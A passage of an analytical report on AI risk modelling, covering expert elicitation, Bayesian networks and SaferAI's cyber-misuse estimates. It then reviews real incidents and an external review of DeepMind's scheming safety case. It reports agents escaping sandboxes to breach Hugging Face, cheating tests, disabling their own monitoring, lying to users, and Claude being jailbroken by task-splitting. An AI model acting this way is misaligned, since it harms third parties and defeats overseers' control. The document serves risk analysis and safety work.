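The way organisers question experts affects how useful the estimates are. Touzet and colleagues recommend formal procedures, training in probability and varied panels. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, then revise their answers after reading a facilitator's summary of the group's answers and reasons. Anonymity makes it harder for a forceful member to dominate the group.

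SaferAI used a modified version for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, and answered again.

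SaferAI reports that a study of this kind takes weeks or months. For a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, the full set of questions came to 50 per expert. To save time, the researchers skipped questions about steps that already had at least an 85 per cent chance of success without AI.

Experts who know that their peers disagree with them should arguably give wider ranges. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their ranges varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted for disagreement and others hardly did. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the starting figure for attacks without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

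These checks measure consistency, but nine consistent experts can still all be wrong, and their accuracy is much harder to check. The researchers point out that no objective data link an AI system's test scores to an increase in real attacks.

A forecasting record for rare events takes a very long time to build. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 1,000. Ten years without a catastrophe are only about 1.1 times as likely if the second expert is right as if the first is, so they are barely evidence for the lower figure. It would take about 330 such years to favour it by 20 to 1. Nobody could yet have shown skill at forecasting AI catastrophes, and the professionals in Tversky and Kahneman's Istanbul study gave inconsistent answers even about a rare event of a familiar kind.

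Experts' forecasting skill can be tested on the steps in a scenario that happen more often. The coding-agent company could ask experts to predict how many malicious requests its agent will accept in next month's tests, then give more weight to those who came close. Skill at this might not carry over to rare events, but there is little reason to trust an expert's estimates of the agent's worst behaviour if they are badly wrong about its ordinary behaviour.

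### Bayesian networks

Analysts need to combine their estimates for the separate steps in a way that allows for dependence between the steps. They can do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose points represent events or conditions and whose arrows show which ones affect others. Each point has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the points that lead into it.

For the coding agent, one arrow could run from "faulty update" to "agent exceeds its permissions" and another from "faulty update" to "alerts fail". Before anyone looks, the chance that the update is faulty is 1 per cent and the chance that the alerts are down is about 3 per cent. Now suppose an engineer notices that the agent has changed another customer's software. This always happens when the update is faulty and 5 per cent of the time when it is sound, so the chance that the update is faulty becomes:

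0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

The chance that the alerts are down rises to about 18 per cent, which gives the engineer good reason to test them at once. If the calculation had treated the failures as independent, the chance would not have changed.

This works only because somebody put the faulty update in the diagram. Touzet and colleagues call the choice of points and arrows a strong assumption that can be difficult to check.

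When experts give ranges instead of single figures, analysts can run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of results. The spread reflects the uncertainty the experts reported, but not the chance that the diagram is wrong.

### Broad bands

In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment (the family of methods that includes fault and event trees) to AI. They think precise probabilities make little sense for new or very rare events, so assessors place each scenario's likelihood in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude. Touzet and colleagues summarise the framework as having six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and nine levels of likelihood.

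Assessors start from a model's capabilities, knowledge and affordances and trace how each could lead to harm. They record their ratings, evidence and assumptions in a workbook, which combines the ratings into a report card. The assumptions may be more useful than the ratings, because another assessor can see which ones to question.

Probability bands avoid false precision in each estimate, but the uncertainty grows when assessors multiply them. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 and 10 per cent, given the steps before it, the chance of all three is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, so three tenfold bands produce a thousandfold range. Placing the result in one middle band on a report card would hide most of that range.

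### Nine models of cyber misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* contains some of the most detailed numerical models of AI risk so far. SaferAI describes the general approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The nine cyber models cover attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each has the same basic formula:

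annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated the loss without useful help from AI, mostly from police, government and industry data. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete a given task from one of two standard tests, Cybench (hacking puzzles) or BountyBench (real software flaws). To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps and asked for the probability of each step given success in the one before, which made it valid to multiply the answers.

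Because the formula multiplies four factors, small changes compound quickly. If AI raised each factor by 20 per cent, the annual loss would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

The human experts worked on only one of the nine models, the ransomware attack on a small company. For the others, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. On the ransomware model, the language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. In places, the human and language model estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten.

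In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, they reduced it. One reason is that the language model expected AI tools to slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. The other is largely a side effect of the arithmetic. SaferAI calculates the mean of a quantity as:

(low + 4 × most likely + high) / 6

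Here low and high are the ends of a curve fitted to the expert's range. Suppose the estimate without AI is most likely 20 attackers, with a low of 10 and a high of 90, which gives a mean of 30. If the language model keeps 20 as the most likely value but gives a range of 15 to 25, the narrower range alone lowers the mean by a third, to 20. The researchers noticed that the language model often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges in these cases, so the apparent reductions are poor evidence that AI hinders such attackers.

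The uncertainty bars on the charts of total risk cover only the middle half of the simulated results. For the human experts' ransomware estimates, the mean is above the top of the bar because a few very large losses pull it up. A reader who took the bar as the range of likely outcomes would miss these losses, which matter most. The ranges generally widen as the assumed AI system becomes more capable, which is reasonable, since nobody had seen such systems in use.

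SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers and considers them better suited to making comparisons and setting priorities. Even comparisons need some caution because most of the figures come from one language model. The "current" level of AI is also out of date, as it was set eleven months before OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity.

The exercise supports SaferAI's argument that numerical estimates show where experts disagree. The nine experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the amount of damage, than about the chance that a step would succeed. Researchers who want to narrow the range of estimates can therefore focus on those quantities.

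### Technical failure in a misuse model

None of SaferAI's nine models includes a technical failure that adds to the harm, and the only malfunctions that affect their results are those that hinder the attacker. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* assumes attackers can fully use the AI system's dangerous capabilities, so its safeguards have already failed or never existed. The researchers suggest a later version could multiply the result by the probability of getting past the safeguards. That would cover the coding agent's failure to refuse, but not its overreach.

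The other approaches come closer to estimating the likelihood of a combined scenario, but none of them does so. Touzet and colleagues draw a small Bayesian network that connects misalignment, insufficient testing and adversarial attacks to harmful outcomes, but it is only an illustration. Wisakanto and colleagues count malfunctions as hazards, but their formula, as quoted by Touzet and colleagues, multiplies the chances that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows. In the coding-agent case, the last term would include both the overreach and the silent alerts without separating them. Carpenter and colleagues' total could include a combined scenario if somebody wrote one, but the underwriters would have to work out for themselves how the failures depend on each other.

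Adding technical failure to a model like SaferAI's need not be complicated. Let A be the expected number of successful attacks a year, d the damage the attacker causes directly, D the extra damage if the change spreads, and q the chance that it spreads unnoticed after a successful attack. Then:

annual loss = A × (d + q × D)

For the coding agent, A is 0.02. Suppose the first customer would lose $1 million and the spread would cost another $50 million. A model of misuse alone gives an average loss of $20,000 a year. If the agent's overreach and the failure of the alerts are independent, q is 0.001 and the average loss is $21,000. With the faulty update, q is about 0.011 and the average loss is about $31,000. If the company knows only the separate rates of 5 and 2 per cent, q could be as high as 0.02 and the average loss as high as $40,000.

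Not knowing how the failures are related changes the estimate of the average loss by a factor of two at most. A company that could absorb a $50 million loss might set its budget using that average. The chance of the loss is much less certain: 1 in 50,000 a year if the failures are independent, about 1 in 4,500 with the faulty update, and possibly as high as 1 in 2,500. A company that such a loss would bankrupt needs a better estimate of that chance, and it can get one fairly cheaply by testing the permission limit and the alerts together after every update.

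## Checking scenarios against incidents and outside review

Scenario writers can draw on real incidents for the causes, conditions and failed barriers in new scenarios. A developer can also test its old scenarios by comparing them with what happened. Both uses are now practical because AI developers have published detailed accounts of several incidents since late 2025.

### Three incidents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group that it links to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Anthropic's model, Claude, did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. To get past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, the operators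 claimed to work for legitimate security firms and split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign and ban the accounts.

Nobody intended the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, with some safeguards off so that the results would show everything the models could do. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the incident back to May, when agents in training received tasks that depended on files they could not reach. The agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then.

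In late June, agents took control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The store broke down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a different flaw. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tests, found user credentials already exposed online, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

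The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the systems of three real organisations in 6 of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other.

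The models at first assumed the real systems were part of the exercise, but they responded to evidence to the contrary in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, reasoned that it was not after all, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

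| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in several targets at once | Finding unknown flaws and pooling discoveries among agents | Breaking into weakly protected systems |
| Propensity | Accepting a cover story; overstating results | Persisting with impossible tasks; cheating on tests | Carrying on after signs that a target was real, though one model stopped |
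| Human act | Operators lied about their purpose and approved the main steps | Staff set impossible tasks by accident, gave many agents the same credentials and let a suspicious test continue | Anthropic and its partner misunderstood each other about internet access |
| Barrier that failed | Training to refuse harmful requests | Network isolation, and the response to early alerts | Network isolation, which nobody had checked thoroughly |

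In both sets of tests, agents had tasks they could not complete as intended, a condition that scenario writers could easily miss. In two of the three Anthropic incidents, the model turned to real systems only after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. The coding agent could face the same condition if a customer asked for a repair that its permissions did not allow. A persistent agent might then look for a way around those limits.

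OpenAI's package store is a real example of a common cause. Agents used it to exchange messages, gain higher privileges and get past the network controls, so weaknesses in one service undermined several protections. OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several independent controls.

The 27 June alert worked, and staff correctly traced it to agents using the store as a message board, but they misjudged how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. A more sensitive alert would not have helped on 27 June, but a rule to stop the test after such a finding might have.

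Deciding how much of an incident to attribute to the model is harder. Anthropic considers its three cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had false information about their surroundings. The false information explains the internal research model's behaviour well, but Opus 4.7's less well. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of those runs, however, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

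Later evidence also weakens this explanation for Mythos 5. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a test that summer by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which the model invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malware. Anthropic found it very difficult to stop the attack, even after telling the model it was dealing with real people. A scenario based on these cases should therefore include both the open connection and the model's tendency to carry on, because closing the connection would not remove that tendency.

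### Whether misuse and failure have coincided

None of the three cases is a combined scenario. The espionage campaign came closest, but its failures either resulted from the misuse or made it less harmful. Claude failed to refuse because the operators deceived it. It also overstated its findings and claimed to have credentials that did not work, which slowed the operators because they had to check everything. In the other two cases, nobody was trying to cause harm.

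A better candidate is the case reported in Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026). People deliberately got into a restricted Anthropic model without permission, helped by a chain of security breaches at other companies. But this is at most a near miss, because the only reported harm was the access itself and the failures were in suppliers' security rather than in the model.

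No incident on the public record clearly combines deliberate misuse, a separate technical failure and serious harm. This is weak evidence that such events are rare. By the 3/n rule, one year without a known case is consistent with a true rate of up to three a year. If only half of such events became public, the rate could be as high as six a year.

The public record is certainly incomplete. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were still working through tens of thousands of cases. Discovery can also take months. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* covers four incidents from June 2026, three of which OpenAI found only in August or September. In one of them, a model downloaded 147,451 rows of private data and did not tell the people running the test.

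OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents at that point. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that the state alleges at least 80 in a lawsuit filed in November. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety, according to Inc. Russia. The two totals may count different things, but the gap is a reason not to treat any published list as complete.

Investigators can miss a combination of misuse and technical failure even when they know about the incident. A team looking for a criminal may stop once it finds one, and a team that studies malfunctions may never ask whether an outsider took advantage. Incident databases can make this worse by giving each event one main cause. For example, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, classes the Anthropic case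 as a malfunction due to misconfiguration. That classification is reasonable, but a reader who searched only for malfunctions or only for attacks would find few combinations even if there were many.

The lack of recorded cases counts against the stronger claim that obvious and very damaging combinations are already common, because victims would probably have noticed some of them.

### Near misses since October 2026

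Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 closely resemble part of the coding-agent case. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search and took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the second incident, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent removed a program's connection to a monitoring system to make the program match a reference version. It then falsely told the user it had not done so.

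Neither case caused any reported harm. According to Denar.mk's *AI агентите ја презедоа контролата*, the monitor in the first case kept running and saving reports, so one barrier had failed but another still worked. OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

The coding-agent event tree still lacks a branch in which the agent disables the alerts. Suppose the agent also switches off the alerts in one out of ten cases where it exceeds its permissions. The chance that the alerts are off when the agent oversteps then rises from 0.02 to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118, and the chance of widespread damage from a malicious request rises almost sixfold. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the behaviour now has a precedent, so an analyst has good reason to add the branch and test how often it occurs.

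A near miss may also depend on a barrier that the developer does not control. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The Associated Press reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic could hardly count on that safeguard in a risk assessment, because it could not be sure that the next website would have one.

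### Comparing incidents with earlier scenarios

A vague scenario can seem to have predicted almost anything. A fairer test is whether someone who had read the scenario beforehand would have known to check the barrier that failed.

By this standard, developers had only partly described the espionage campaign before it happened. Anthropic says it had predicted that models would become more useful to attackers, but that the speed of the change stood out. It had also reported an earlier AI-assisted attack that people directed much more closely. A reader of that material would have expected more capable attacks, but might not have thought to test whether Claude could recognise an attack broken into harmless-looking tasks.

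OpenAI had also described part of the Hugging Face breach in its 2025 framework, since the agents showed much of the unaided hacking ability that the framework calls Critical. But OpenAI's definition of that level does not include its own tests as the starting point, agents that cooperate without permission, or a package store that leads to the internet. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals.

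Anthropic's account of its misconfigured tests cites no earlier scenario that covered them. Anthropic writes that a test range containing only fictional material may appear low-risk, and that developers need to change how they model such threats. This suggests that Anthropic had not written such a scenario, although it may have had one it did not publish.

In all three cases, the material developers had published was most accurate about capability and least accurate about the setting. This fits Ziosi and colleagues' complaint that companies give too little attention to affordances and deployment in their frameworks. Three cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but they are a good reason for scenario writers to spend further time on connections, credentials and staff procedures rather than on another description of what a model can do.

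### Making a real event worse

In downward counterfactual analysis, which the catastrophe-risk specialist Gordon Woo has promoted, the analyst takes a real event, changes one condition for the worse and works out what would have followed. This is useful when events are rare, because each one can yield several scenarios. It also requires less speculation than inventing a whole scenario, because everything before the change actually happened and the analyst has to defend only the change and its consequences.

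An analyst can turn the Hugging Face breach into a combined scenario by adding a malicious person. From 9 to 13 July, the agents stored credentials and other material from the attack in an outside account, and some of it was publicly accessible. OpenAI began removing the public material around 20 July, when it made the connection to Hugging Face. In this scenario, a criminal comes across the account on 12 July and finds working credentials there.

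The criminal would have gained access without needing the skill to break in. Hugging Face was already responding and had replaced at least two of the credentials by 20 July, so some of this access would have ended early. But OpenAI would not have known for about a week that there was anything to clean up. The agents were looking for answers to a test, but a criminal might have sold the access or damaged systems that other companies relied on.

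In this version, a technical failure enables misuse. When agents escape, staff should therefore also assume that other people can reach whatever the agents have collected, and cancel the affected credentials before working out what happened. Better isolation would also prevent the scenario, but it would not protect material that had already leaked.

Adding the malicious person at an earlier point gives a different scenario. The agents acted on notes from other agents, which they could not verify. If a dishonest employee had been able to leave a note, they might have directed agents that were already out of control towards a chosen target. In this scenario, misuse worsens the harm from a technical failure, and the fix is to verify who wrote a message or to block the channel.

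OpenAI also concludes from the incident that criminals will build their own groups of attacking agents. This threat is serious, and OpenAI considers it near-term. But this scenario replaces the technical failure with misuse instead of combining the two, because the agents would be doing what their owners wanted.

The method's main limit is that its scenarios stay close to past incidents. An analyst who starts from the Hugging Face breach will produce more computer intrusions and is unlikely to arrive at a biological attack. British officials made a similar mistake when they based their only scenario for new diseases on SARS. The method also depends on which incidents companies disclose and which condition the analyst thinks to change. It works best alongside a grid or a fault tree, which can produce combinations unlike any recorded incident.

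### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Outside reviewers can look for scenarios missing from both the incident record and the developer's own analysis. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, did this for a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. Six reviewers from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London worked on it for about a day a week over three months.

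The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro rests on the claim that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans. Google DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini fell short on both, though falling short on either would be enough for the argument.

The reviewers drew up their own risk pathways, partly to decide how strict to be, since a claim of safety needs stronger evidence if there are credible routes to severe harm. They also wanted to know which safeguard failures would matter, and whether any route required neither stealth nor awareness, which would undermine the argument. They recommend that reviewers draw up their own pathways before reading the developer's, so that the developer's version does not shape their thinking.

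They described four kinds of pathway:

- a misaligned model weakens tests or monitoring during routine work, and a more capable successor exploits the gaps;
- staff rely on AI so much that they no longer understand the systems they oversee, even though the model is not misaligned;
- a misaligned model causes severe harm directly, through steps that each look harmless;
- an employee's mistake creates the conditions in which a model causes harm that nobody intended.

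The second and fourth kinds do not need a scheming model, and the reviewers stress that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm. In one of their three examples of an employee's mistake, a researcher tests an agent in a sandbox with powerful credentials and an open internet connection. In another, an employee reviewing an agent's faulty change to a cloud service approves it, and critical services such as payments and hospital systems fail.

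In the third example, a combined scenario, an engineer in a hurry gives an AI security tool broad access, and the tool writes a repair that passes its tests but introduces a new weakness, which outsiders find and exploit widely. Stealth and awareness would help the model in all three examples but are not necessary in any of them, so tests for those abilities could be entirely accurate and still not rule the examples out. The reviewers judged all three moderately plausible without further safeguards, though this is their opinion rather than a measured probability.

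The reviewers support the point with two accidents that involved no AI misalignment. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million computers in 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after it installed faulty code. Only the CrowdStrike outage clearly meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion or 100 deaths.

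Google DeepMind could also reply that accidents are irrelevant because its argument was about scheming. That would fairly defend the paper's reasoning, but not its headline claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers suggest narrowing this claim or adding arguments that cover the other pathways.

The reviewers found a similar gap between categories. Google DeepMind's framework assesses misuse, misalignment and AI research separately, so it does not cover misuse combined with misalignment. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case was meant to cover someone misusing a scheming model.

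The review, dated 27 April 2026, gave its sandbox example about three months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. A reader would have known to check whether a test environment could reach the internet and which credentials its agents held. The reviewers also warned that copies of a model might coordinate through shared resources, as OpenAI's agents did. The example doesn't fully match OpenAI's incident, because OpenAI's agents broke through network controls and the sandbox in the example had none. The reviewers listed many pathways, including unsafe robots and attacks on financial systems, which made it more likely that one would match a real incident. Even so, with almost no inside information, they described the setting of these incidents better than the developers' own published scenarios had.

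The reviewers want developers to supply their own analysis of risk pathways, including those that involve human error, excessive permissions and gradual over-reliance on AI. Developers should also describe the whole system in use, including its tools, monitors and staff, and state which changes would invalidate the safety case. Reviewers should see examples of failures and near misses, under controlled access if necessary. Reviewers and developers should then exchange challenges and answers over several rounds.

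No such exchange took place here. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the paper includes no reply and none appears to be public. The reviewers were unsure whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on Gemini's release or meant it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision, so some of their criticism may be harsher than the document deserves. They are also not fully independent of the other critics, because Henry Papadatos, who co-wrote two of the works on AI risk management discussed earlier, helped conceive the project.

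A developer can also limit what outsiders find by setting the scope of their work. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited the analysis to events between 7 and 13 July. The message board began in May and the alert came on 27 June, so outsiders depend on OpenAI's account of why its staff did not act sooner.

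In November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material. Under similar terms, a reviewer of the coding agent might see a week of its work without learning that an engineer had switched off the alerts the week before.
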